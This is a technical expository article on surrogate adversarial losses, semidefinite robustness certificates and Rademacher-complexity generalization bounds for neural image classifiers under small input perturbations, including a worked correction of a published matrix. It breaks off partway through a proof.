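# Surrogate adversarial losses and generalization bounds for robust neural networks

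## Why is the worst-case loss of a neural network hard to bound, and how can a larger loss help?

A surrogate adversarial loss is a computable upper bound on the worst loss an adversary can cause by slightly changing a machine-learning model's input. The models are mostly neural networks that classify images. Since 2013 researchers have known that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network give a confident wrong answer. A network is robust if it stays correct under every change of a stated size. Surrogate losses can certify robustness on single inputs. They also appear in generalization bounds, theorems that limit how badly a model can do on new data, given how it did on its training data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, and Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*,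 independently derived the first two bounds of this sort for neural networks at nearly the same time.

### The adversary and the quantities to bound

A threat model is a description of what the adversary may do. Let x be an input with d numerical coordinates and y its correct label. A photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, for instance, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. The adversary knows the network f, including its weights, and may replace x with any x′ within distance ε of it, while the label stays y. The allowed inputs form a ball of radius ε around x, whose shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ball is a box and the adversary may change every pixel by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. Most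 experiments on CIFAR-10 use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of the network's output f(x) when the label is y. The adversarial loss is the largest loss within the ball:

ℓ_adv(f; x, y) = max { ℓ(f(x′), y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The expected worst-case loss on new data is the robust risk, R_rob(f), and the average worst-case loss over the n training examples is the robust training risk, R_rob,n(f). Their difference, R_rob(f) − R_rob,n(f), is the robust generalization gap. The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary picks a separate x′ for each example, after training has fixed the weights.

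### How large the gap is in practice

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed training networks by minimizing the robust training risk directly, which is called adversarial training. At each step, an attack searches the ball around each example for an input with high loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. The simplest attack, FGSM, takes one step of size ε in the direction of the sign of the gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps and projects back onto the ball whenever a step leaves it.

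Yin and colleagues report that PGD training of a residual network on CIFAR-10 reached about 96% adversarial accuracy on the training set but only 47% on the test set. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported the same 47%, about 50 points below the training accuracy, but found only a small gap on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Standard image classifiers rarely overfit as badly as these CIFAR-10 models did, so these early results suggested that something about the adversarial setting made generalization harder.

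Adversarially trained networks can have low robust training error but high robust test error, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists as a persistent challenge. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, against a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Its robust error was 0.02% on the training set and 58.92% on the test set, a gap of 58.90 points. The same architecture trained normally had a gap of 10.45 points on unperturbed images. Xiao and colleagues put the best adversarial training recipes at around 80% robust accuracy on the training set and 60% on the test set, a gap of about 20 points. Training for longer can make test performance worse. In the CIFAR-10 runs shown in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), test performance declines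 after its best epoch while robust training error keeps falling, and the effect is stronger at larger ε.

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes, each drawn from a spherical Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, scaled so that a single example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% ordinary error. They proved that under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, any learning algorithm with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has a robust error close to one half. The result covers only this artificial distribution, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples are needed for photographs.

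An attack finds some bad input, not necessarily the worst, so any loss measured this way is a lower bound on the adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Researchers usually measure the generalization gap by fixing one attack and subtracting test accuracy from training accuracy under it. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) states this convention explicitly and uses PGD with ten steps. Both accuracies err on the high side, so their difference could be too large or too small.

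### Rademacher complexity and the standard bound

A generalization bound has to hold for whichever network training happens to produce, and that network depends on the data. The usual way to deal with this is to prove a statement about all the networks in a class at once, and to pay for the size of the class. Rademacher complexity measures that size. Let H be a class of functions and let z₁, …, zₙ be the sample S. Draw n random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best function in H lines up with them:

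Rad_S(H) = (1/n) · E_σ [ sup over h in H of Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ) ]

If H contains a single function, the random signs cancel on average and the complexity is zero. At the other extreme, if the losses in H lie between 0 and 1 and H can produce any pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, the best function equals 1 where the sign is positive and 0 elsewhere. On average half the signs are positive, so the complexity is 1/2.

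For any loss with values between 0 and 1, write R(f) for the expected loss on new data and R_n(f) for the average over n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples, every f in the class F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + 2 · Rad_S(ℓ_F) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here ℓ_F is the class of losses, one function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) for each f in F. The bound goes back to Bartlett and Mendelson in 2002. Its last term, the confidence term, is small, about 0.022 with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, so the bound's usefulness depends mainly on the complexity term. For the rich class above, the complexity term equals 1, and the bound still holds but is uninformative, since no loss in this range exceeds 1.

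The theorem also applies to the adversarial loss, which lies between 0 and 1 if ℓ does. The same inequality holds with R_rob, R_rob,n and the class of adversarial losses in place of the originals. The Rademacher complexity of that class is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

Two standard tools make these complexities easier to bound. The first, contraction, removes the loss function from the problem. If the slope of a function φ never exceeds c in absolute value, then applying φ to every member of a class of functions multiplies the Rademacher complexity of that class by at most c. To use contraction, we write the loss as a function of a single number. For a classifier with K classes, this number is the margin M(f(x), y), which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the classifier is correct.

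The other tool is the ramp loss φ_γ. It equals 1 when the margin is zero or below, 0 when the margin is γ or above, and falls linearly in between, so its slope is at most 1/γ. Because the loss is 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, a bound on the expected ramp loss also bounds the error rate. The loss is at most 1 on examples with margin below γ and 0 on the rest, so the training term is at most the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by a margin below γ. A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but raises the training term.

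The ramp loss never increases as the margin grows. An adversary who wants the largest loss therefore wants the smallest margin, and the maximum moves inside:

max over x′ of φ_γ( M(f(x′), y) ) = φ_γ( min over x′ of M(f(x′), y) )

So the whole problem comes down to one question: how small can the adversary make the margin?

### Linear classifiers, where the worst case has a formula

For a linear classifier the answer takes one line. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the score be ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wⱼxⱼ, so that the margin is y⟨w, x⟩. Under an ℓ∞ attack the adversary adds to each coordinate a number δⱼ between −ε and ε, which changes the margin by y·wⱼ·δⱼ. The coordinates do not interact. The best choice for each is δⱼ = −yε·sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|, and the sum over coordinates gives

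min over x′ of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

If w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2) and y = +1, the margin is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a worst-case margin of 0.8 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.5, which the adversary attains at x′ = (0.4, 0.3). Under a ramp loss with γ = 1, the ordinary loss is 0.2 and the adversarial loss is 0.5. With ε = 0.3, the worst-case margin is −0.1, so the predicted label flips and the adversarial loss is 1.

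Khim and Loh give the penalty for any ℓp attack as ε‖w‖_q, where the dual exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ2 attack, q = 2, so in the example with ε = 0.1 the attack reduces the margin by 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.22, compared with 0.3 for the ℓ∞ attack.

The penalty does not depend on x, which also makes the statistical analysis easy. In the Rademacher sum, the term −ε‖w‖₁ appears once per example with a random sign, so it contributes −ε‖w‖₁·Σσᵢ. The sum of n random signs typically has magnitude about √n, so after division by n, the attack adds at most about ε·max‖w‖₁/√n to the complexity. Yin and colleagues proved that this estimate is right up to a constant factor, and that the adversarial complexity is never below the ordinary one.

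The size of the extra term depends on the constraint on w. If training keeps ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the term is at most εW/√n, whatever the dimension. If training keeps only ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, and the term grows with the square root of the dimension. The ordinary complexity under the same constraint is of order W‖x‖₂/√n, so the attack's relative effect depends on how ε√d compares with ‖x‖₂. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ε√d is about 1.74, while an image whose pixel values are all around 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28. On data like that the attack adds about 6%, and the ratio does not change with resolution, because both terms grow like √d. The dimension matters more for sparse data, where most coordinates are zero but the adversary can still change all of them. The linear theory therefore shows that robust generalization is harder, but it hardly accounts for a gap of 50 points.

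### First obstacle: the inner maximum

A network with L weight matrices computes

f(x) = W_L ρ( W_{L−1} ρ( … ρ(W₁x) … ) )

where the ReLU function ρ replaces every negative number by zero. With L = 2 there is one hidden layer. Already here the margin, as a function of the input, has many separate valleys, and the coordinates interact: the best change to one pixel depends on which hidden units the other pixels have switched on.

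Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives an example in which computing a network's largest output over an ℓ∞ ball is NP-hard. The network is built from an arbitrary graph, with one input coordinate per vertex and two hidden units per edge, ρ(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ρ(xⱼ − xᵢ), which add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The output g(x) is the sum of all hidden units. Every coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, so the inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point where all coordinates are 1/2. If all coordinates but one stay fixed, g is a convex function of the remaining one, so its largest value lies at 0 or at 1. Repeating this for each coordinate in turn shows that g reaches its maximum at a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Such a point splits the vertices into two groups, and g counts the edges between them. The maximum of g is therefore the size of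 the graph's maximum cut, which no algorithm can compute in polynomial time on all graphs unless P = NP.

The difficulty extends beyond this construction. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest successful ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that checking an upper bound on the output is hard for one hidden layer and a single output, over any set of inputs that contains an open set. Every ball of positive radius contains one, so changing the norm or shrinking ε does not remove the hardness in general. *Parameterized Hardness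 of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating the maximum within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. One can enumerate the regions on which the network is linear and solve a linear program in each, but the number of regions can grow like the network's width raised to the power (L − 1)d, and d is in the thousands for a small photograph.

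These results concern the worst network in a class, and trained networks may be easier to verify. Soltanalian tested whether the hard cases depend on finely tuned weights by adding independent random noise to every weight and bias, and proved that exact verification stays hard at a fixed noise level, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. An adversary still designs the base network, though, so the result does not imply that ordinary trained networks are hard to verify. For small networks, the exact worst case can be computed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports exact smallest perturbations for MNIST networks, two to three orders of magnitude faster than the earlier exact verifier Reluplex. There is still no exact method that works for networks of all sizes.

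Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found many distinct local maxima with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. This suggests that PGD comes close to the true maximum on such networks, though they conceded that their search does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss. PGD may be good enough for training, but a proof needs an upper bound on the loss, which PGD cannot provide however many times it is restarted.

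### Second obstacle: the worst input moves with the weights

Computing the worst-case loss exactly would give the robust training risk, but the generalization bound also contains the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Controlling that term requires an argument about all the networks in the class at once.

For ordinary losses the argument goes layer by layer. In the version known as peeling, one takes off the last weight matrix, bounds its effect by its norm M_L, and is left with a class of networks one layer shallower:

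Rad_S(networks with L layers) ≤ 2 · M_L · Rad_S(networks with L − 1 layers)

After L − 1 such steps, only a linear class remains, and its complexity is easy to compute. The other common method uses covering numbers. It approximates the class by a finite list of networks and counts them, again one layer at a time.

Both routes assume that the training examples x₁, …, xₙ are the same for every network in the class and for every truncated version of those networks. In the adversarial setting, as Xiao and colleagues explain, each network is evaluated at its worst input xᵢ′(f), which depends on the weights. For example, let d = 1, x = 1, ε = 0.5 and y = +1, and let f(x) = v·ρ(x). The adversary minimizes f. For the inner part ρ(x) alone, the worst input is 0.5. The full network has the same worst input when v = 1, but when v = −1 its worst input is 1.5, the opposite end of the interval. Peeling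 removes the factor v but leaves the inner network evaluated at the worst inputs of the full network. This does not give the adversarial complexity of the inner network, so the recursion stops at its first step.

Covering arguments fail at a similar point. To show that two networks with nearly equal weights have nearly equal losses, the usual proof compares their outputs at the same x. But the worst-case loss evaluates each network at its own worst input, and the two inputs may be far apart. In 2018 nobody knew how to solve this problem for neural networks. Xiao and colleagues have since solved it with a bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity that holds at any depth.

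### Replacing the loss by a larger one

Both obstacles come from the maximum over x′. The surrogate approach gives up on that maximum and puts in its place a loss ℓ_sur that contains no maximum over inputs and satisfies

ℓ_sur(f; x, y) ≥ ℓ_adv(f; x, y) for every x, every y and every f in the class.

Most constructions start from the margin. If m(x, y) is provably no larger than the smallest margin in the ball, then φ_γ(m(x, y)) is a surrogate adversarial loss, because the ramp loss φ_γ never increases with the margin. This surrogate also stays between 0 and 1. In statistics, "surrogate" has an older meaning, which is a smoother replacement for the count of errors, such as the hinge loss. That replacement does not remove the maximum over the adversary's perturbations.

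Write R_sur(f) for the surrogate risk, the expected surrogate loss on new data, and R_sur,n(f) for the surrogate training risk, its average over the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

R_rob(f) ≤ R_sur(f) ≤ R_sur,n(f) + 2 · Rad_S(surrogate losses) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The left inequality requires no statistics, because if one loss is at least as large as another at every point, its average is at least as large too. The surrogate must therefore be at least as large as the adversarial loss at every input the data can produce, and for every f in the class, since we don't know beforehand which network training will return. A surrogate that exceeds the adversarial loss on the training images but falls below it on some new ones would invalidate this step.

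The right-hand inequality is the standard bound applied to ℓ_sur. It requires the surrogate to be bounded. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit unless the network's scores are limited. The training examples must also be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data, and the class, the radius ε and the margin parameter γ must be fixed before looking at the sample. Because ℓ_sur is computed on the unperturbed examples, its inputs no longer depend on the weights, so the layer-by-layer arguments may work again.

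A loss that is smaller than the adversarial loss cannot bound it from above, however well the smaller loss generalizes. Suppose that a network's expected adversarial loss is 0.5, but an attack finds an average loss of only 0.3. A generalization bound might prove that the loss under this attack will stay below 0.35 on new data, but it would not limit how large the adversarial loss could be.

The graph network makes the two directions concrete. Take a triangle, with three vertices and three edges, so that g(x) is at most 2 on the box. Let a classifier give the correct class a constant score c and the other class the score g(x), and let the adversary start from the centre of the box, where g = 0 and the margin is c. At the centre every hidden unit receives exactly zero, the gradient is zero by the usual convention, and FGSM does not move. (PGD with a random start does find the maximum on a triangle.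 On large graphs no efficient search can be sure to.) For an upper limit on g, one can bound each edge separately: no |xᵢ − xⱼ| exceeds 1, so g is at most 3. More crudely, one can bound each of the six hidden units separately by 1, which gives 6. Both limits ignore the fact that a single input has to serve all the terms at once. With γ = 1 the results are these:

| How the smallest margin is estimated | Margin if c = 4 | Loss | Margin if c = 1.5 | Loss |
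|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the centre | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Exact minimum | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Bound on each edge | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Bound on each hidden unit | −2 | 1 | −4.5 | 1 |

For c = 1.5, the adversary can change the classifier's answer, but FGSM fails to find the attack. Both upper bounds on g allow for this attack, as any valid upper bound must. For c = 4, the classifier is safe. The bound on edges proves this, but the bound on hidden units is too loose to rule out an attack.

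The difference between the surrogate and the adversarial loss, called the slack, adds to the surrogate training risk. For example, the constant loss 1 is a valid surrogate with zero complexity, but it only bounds the robust risk by 1 plus the confidence term. A useful surrogate must stay close to the adversarial loss on the networks people train, and the class of surrogate losses must also have small complexity. The resulting bound is on the robust risk, and whether it gives any information about the robust generalization gap is disputed.

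The two founding constructions both produce a provable lower bound on the margin. Khim and Loh's tree transform lets the adversary choose a separate perturbation for each path through the network. Yin and colleagues subtract a penalty from the ordinary margin, which they compute with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem solvable in polynomial time.

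## How does the semidefinite surrogate work for one hidden layer?

The semidefinite penalty that Yin and colleagues subtract from the margin was first used to certify individual networks. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) derived an upper bound on what an ℓ∞ adversary can do to a network with one hidden layer.

Take two classes first. Let f(x) be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This is the margin with its sign reversed, so the adversary wants f to be large and succeeds once f is positive. With m hidden units,

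f(x) = vᵀρ(Wx) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ρ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)

Here wⱼ is row j of the m × d matrix W, and vⱼ is the output weight from hidden unit j to the wrong class minus its output weight to the correct class.

### From the attack to a quadratic program

Suppose the adversary moves the input from x to x′ in a straight line. The change in f is the integral of its slope along that line. At each point x̃ on the way, the slope in the direction x′ − x is ⟨∇f(x̃), x′ − x⟩. No coordinate of x′ − x exceeds ε, so this is at most ε‖∇f(x̃)‖₁, just as the penalty for a linear classifier is ε‖w‖₁. The whole line lies inside the ball, which gives

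f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max over x̃ in the ball of ‖∇f(x̃)‖₁

The ReLU has no derivative at zero, but the inequality survives because f is differentiable almost everywhere.

FGSM uses only the gradient at x. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that a defence that only flattens the loss at the training points tends to make the loss surface bend sharply near them, so the gradient at x doesn't predict how the loss changes nearby. The inequality avoids this problem by using the steepest gradient anywhere in the ball, but finding that gradient is intractable in general.

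With one hidden layer the gradient has a simple form. A hidden unit contributes vⱼwⱼ when it is active and nothing when it is not, so ∇f(x̃) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼwⱼ, where the slope aⱼ is 1 or 0. Which units are active depends on x̃. The relaxation ignores this dependence and lets the slopes take any values between 0 and 1:

‖∇f(x̃)‖₁ ≤ max over a in [0,1]ᵐ of ‖Wᵀdiag(v)a‖₁ = max over a in [0,1]ᵐ and t in [−1,1]ᵈ of tᵀWᵀdiag(v)a

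The matrix diag(v) has the entries of v on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last expression follows because a sum of absolute values is the largest sum you can get by choosing a sign for each term. The vector t contains these signs, one per input coordinate.

This step can make the bound much looser. The units ρ(x₁ − x₂) and ρ(x₂ − x₁) are never active together, but the program allows both slopes to be 1. The penalty is also the same for every input x. If f(x) = ρ(x₁ − x₂) and ε = 0.1, an adversary who starts at x = (0, 1) can't change f, because the unit stays off throughout the ball. The penalty there is still 0.2.

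The new problem is a quadratic program because it maximizes a sum of products tᵢaⱼ. It is still NP-hard, as the graph network from the previous section shows. When the starting point is the centre of the box and ε = 1/2, the two hidden units for an edge between vertices i and j contribute (tᵢ − tⱼ) times the difference of their slopes, and the best slopes turn this into |tᵢ − tⱼ|. With signs ±1, this equals 2 for an edge between the two groups and 0 for an edge within a group. Multiplying by ε makes each edge between the groups count as 1, so the value of the program is exactly the graph's maximum cut.

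### From signs to a semidefinite matrix

In 1995 Goemans and Williamson had shown how to approximate the maximum cut with a semidefinite program, and Raghunathan and colleagues took the same route. First put the slopes on the same scale as the signs, by writing aⱼ = (1 + uⱼ)/2 with uⱼ between −1 and 1. The quantity to maximize becomes

½ · tᵀWᵀv + ½ · tᵀWᵀdiag(v)u

Every term is now a product of two entries of the vector y = (1, t, u), which has D = 1 + d + m entries. Collect all such products in the matrix P = yyᵀ. The objective is then linear in P. It equals ¼⟨Q(v, W), P⟩, where ⟨Q, P⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and Q consists of these blocks:

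| | 1 | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | vᵀW | 0 |
| **t** | Wᵀv | 0 | Wᵀdiag(v) |
| **u** | 0 | diag(v)W | 0 |

The factor is ¼ rather than ½ because each product appears twice in a symmetric matrix.

A matrix of the form yyᵀ with all entries of y between −1 and 1 has three properties: its diagonal entries are at most 1, it is positive semidefinite, and it has rank one. Only the rank condition makes the problem hard, and the relaxation drops it. A matrix is positive semidefinite, written P ⪰ 0, exactly when its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors. So each sign, which could only point left or right, becomes a vector of length at most 1 that may point anywhere in a D-dimensional space. The result is

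f(x′) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max { ⟨Q(v, W), P⟩ : P ⪰ 0, diag(P) ≤ 1 }

Standard solvers can handle this problem. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) identifies it as an instance of Shor's relaxation, a general method for quadratic programs, and notes that with one hidden layer it overestimates the quadratic program's value by at most a constant factor. Since the entries of t multiply only 1 or entries of u, Grothendieck's inequality bounds that factor below 1.79.

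On the triangle, the quadratic program gives the exact maximum, 2. The semidefinite program replaces the sign at each vertex with a unit vector. The sum of the distances between these vectors is largest when they are at angles of 120°. Each pair is then √3 apart, so the sum is 3√3 ≈ 5.20, compared with at most 4 for signs. Multiplying by ε = 1/2 gives an upper bound on g of about 2.60, which is tighter than the 3 from bounding each edge and the 6 from bounding each hidden unit. If the correct class has a constant score of c = 4, this bound guarantees a margin of at least 1.40.

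### A misprint in the published matrix

The matrix in the table above differs from the published one, which is wrong. The published matrix sets the block between the constant 1 and the input signs t to zero, and instead couples the constant to the hidden units u through 1ᵀWᵀdiag(v), where 1ᵀ is a row of ones.

The error first appears in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. The paper's formula for the quadratic program correctly has tᵀWᵀdiag(v) multiplying (1 + u), which gives the term tᵀWᵀv when expanded. The error occurs on the next line, where the terms are put into a matrix. The ICLR 2018 version and the October 2020 revision contain the same matrix, and Yin and colleagues reproduce it in their Theorem 7.

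A network with one hidden unit is enough to show that the difference matters. Let f(x) = ρ(x₁ − x₂), x = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, so that W = (1, −1) and v = 1. The adversary's best input is (1.1, −0.1), which raises f from 1 to 1.2. With the correct matrix,

⟨Q, P⟩ = 2(t₁ − t₂) + 2(t₁ − t₂)u

for signs, and its maximum is 8, at t = (1, −1) and u = 1. Vectors of length at most 1 can't do better. The penalty is (0.1/4) × 8 = 0.2, the true increase. In the printed matrix, the constant's coupling to the hidden unit is the sum of the entries of W, which is 1 − 1 = 0. Only the term 2(t₁ − t₂)u remains, with maximum 4, so the penalty is 0.1. The adversary can do twice as much damage as the printed theorem allows.

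The printed matrix can therefore produce a false certificate. Subtracting a constant from the network, so that f(x) = ρ(x₁ − x₂) − 1.15, leaves the gradient and hence the penalty unchanged. At x = (1, 0) the correct class leads by 0.15. The printed matrix gives a worst-case bound of −0.15 + 0.1 = −0.05, which certifies the input as safe, but the attack reaches +0.05 and changes the predicted class.

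The printed matrix corresponds to maximizing ½(1 + t)ᵀWᵀdiag(v)u, where the factors (1 + tᵢ)/2 run from 0 to 1 and the uⱼ run from −1 to 1. These ranges are swapped, so the slopes of the ReLU may be negative and the adversary may push every pixel in only one direction. The attack in the example above needs to move x₁ up and x₂ down at the same time, which the printed matrix rules out.

The misprint changes the penalty by at most a factor of two. Let N be the maximum after the constant's row and column are deleted from either matrix. Restoring them cannot lower the maximum, because the constant's vector can be orthogonal to all the others. It also cannot more than double the maximum, because the added terms have the same form as the old ones, with a single common vector in place of all the tᵢ or all the uⱼ. Both penalties therefore lie between N and 2N, up to the same factor ε/4, and doubling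 the printed penalty always gives a valid one. On the triangle, the two matrices agree because all the constant's couplings cancel in both. Whether the misprint affects any published certificate depends on which matrix the experimenters' code used, which can't be determined from the text alone.

### Training a network to be certifiable

Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to make the penalty part of training, but solving a semidefinite program at every gradient step would be far too slow. They used its dual instead. For any numbers μ₁, …, μ_D and any allowed P,

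⟨Q, P⟩ = ⟨Q − diag(μ), P⟩ + Σᵢ μᵢPᵢᵢ ≤ D · λ⁺(Q − diag(μ)) + Σᵢ max(μᵢ, 0)

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. The inequality holds because the diagonal entries of P lie between 0 and 1 and so add up to at most D. Duality theory adds that the best choice of μ turns it into an equality.

Training then treats μ as extra parameters and minimizes the ordinary classification loss plus a multiple of the right-hand side, over the weights and μ together. The slowest part of each step is finding the top eigenvector of one matrix per pair of classes. Ten digits make 45 pairs, so the algorithm saves time by drawing one class at random and updating only its nine pairs. Since every μ gives a valid upper bound, the μ found in training already provides a certificate for the network. In the experiments, this certificate was nearly as good as the one from solving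 the program exactly.

On MNIST with 500 hidden units and ε = 0.1, the trained network had an ordinary test error of 4.2% and an error of about 16% under PGD. Its certified error, the share of test images for which the surrogate does not guarantee a correct answer under every allowed perturbation, was 35%. So no attack within ε = 0.1 could make the network misclassify more than 35% of the test set. This method and concurrent work by Kolter and Wong, who used linear programs, provided the first trainable certificates of this kind for networks with a hidden layer.

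The certificate was much less useful on networks trained without it. On all five networks tested, the semidefinite bound was tighter than two cruder bounds that multiply ε√d by the norms of the weight matrices. But on a network of the same size trained against PGD, it stayed far above the 11% error under that attack. A network trained with Kolter and Wong's linear programs had a certified error of 26% by their method and 93% by the semidefinite one. In the reverse test, the linear programs gave a certified error of 99% on the network that the semidefinite program certified at 35%. Certifying a network trained without the semidefinite certificate also requires solving the semidefinite programs after training, which takes about ten minutes per pair of classes and eight hours per model. This is done only once per model because the penalty does not depend on the image.

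Later semidefinite programs are tighter. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, relaxed the ReLU instead of the gradient. The new program works for any depth and gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that under mild assumptions this later relaxation is exact for a least-squares version of the attack problem with one hidden layer, and explained why it is usually conservative with several. Other semidefinite programs, described in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. The generalization bound below applies to the original program of January 2018, and its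 proof relies on that program's crudest feature, a penalty that is the same for every image.

### The surrogate for many classes

With K classes, let W₁ be the first-layer matrix and let wₖ now denote row k of W₂, which holds the output weights of class k. For a correct class y and a wrong class y′, the derivation applies with v = w_y′ − w_y and gives the penalty (ε/4) · max⟨Q(w_y′ − w_y, W₁), P⟩. This penalty depends on both y and y′. Yin and colleagues remove both dependences in their Lemma 1.

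The matrix Q is linear in its first argument, so Q(w_y′ − w_y, W₁) = Q(w_y′, W₁) + Q(−w_y, W₁). The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, and each of the two maxima is at most the largest one over all classes and both signs. The pairwise penalty is therefore at most (ε/4) × 2 times that largest value, which is how ε/4 becomes ε/2. Define

pen(f) = (ε/2) · max over classes k of max { ⟨Q(wₖ, W₁), P⟩ : P ⪰ 0, diag(P) ≤ 1 }

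ℓ_sur(f; x, y) = φ_γ( M(f(x), y) − pen(f) )

(The published definition also maximizes over a sign in front of Q. It makes no difference, because reversing the direction of all the vectors for t turns Q into −Q.)

No perturbation in the ball can raise a wrong class's score relative to the correct class's by more than pen(f), so M(f(x), y) − pen(f) is a lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. This makes ℓ_sur a surrogate adversarial loss. Computing it requires one forward pass per image, plus K semidefinite programs for the whole network.

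The surrogate loss is guaranteed to bound the adversarial loss from above only with the corrected matrix. Suppose two classes have scores ρ(x₁ − x₂) and −ρ(x₁ − x₂), the first class is correct, and x = (1, 0), ε = 0.1 and γ = 2. The margin is 2, and the adversary can lower it to 1.6, which gives an adversarial loss of 0.2. The corrected matrix gives a penalty of 0.4 and a surrogate loss of 0.2, equal to the adversarial loss. The printed matrix gives a penalty of 0.2 and a surrogate loss of 0.1, which is below the adversarial loss.

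Using one penalty for all pairs can also overestimate a pair's penalty by up to a factor of two. For example, if only the wrong class gives the hidden unit nonzero weight, the pairwise penalty is half of pen(f). In exchange, the effect of the attack on a given network is now a single number, which makes the statistics easy.

### The generalization bound

Theorem 8 of Yin and colleagues concerns one-hidden-layer networks whose weights satisfy four limits, fixed in advance:

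- ‖W₁‖_σ ≤ s₁ and ‖W₂‖_σ ≤ s₂, where the spectral norm ‖·‖_σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector;
- ‖W₁‖₁ ≤ b₁, where ‖W₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of W₁;
- ‖w₁‖₂ + … + ‖w_K‖₂ ≤ b₂, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the output weight vectors.

Let X be the d × n matrix of training inputs, ‖X‖_F the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and d_max the largest of d, m and K. For any fixed γ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

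Pr[ some x′ in the ball is misclassified ] ≤ T + A + B + C

with

T = share of training examples with M(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ γ + pen(f)

A = (2/γ) · [ 4/n^(3/2) + (60 · log n · log(2d_max) / n) · s₁s₂ · ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) )^(3/2) · ‖X‖_F ]

B = 2εb₁b₂ / (γ√n)

C = 3 · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

The published theorem has 1/γ in A, but the steps of its proof give 2/γ. The only other change from the published version is the corrected matrix inside pen(f).

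The proof starts from the standard bound for the surrogate. Because the surrogate is a ramp loss, the left side is at least the probability of a successful attack and the training term is at most T. The confidence term is C, and the remaining term is twice the Rademacher complexity of the surrogate losses.

Contraction removes the ramp at the price of a factor 1/γ. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the complexity splits in two:

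Rad_S(surrogate losses) ≤ (1/γ) · [ Rad_S(margins) + Rad_S(penalties) ]

The margins here are computed at the unperturbed training inputs, so any known bound for standard networks can be used. Yin and colleagues use the covering-number bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017, which gives the term in square brackets in A.

The penalty pen(f) has the same value on every example, so it comes out of the Rademacher sum, as it did for linear classifiers:

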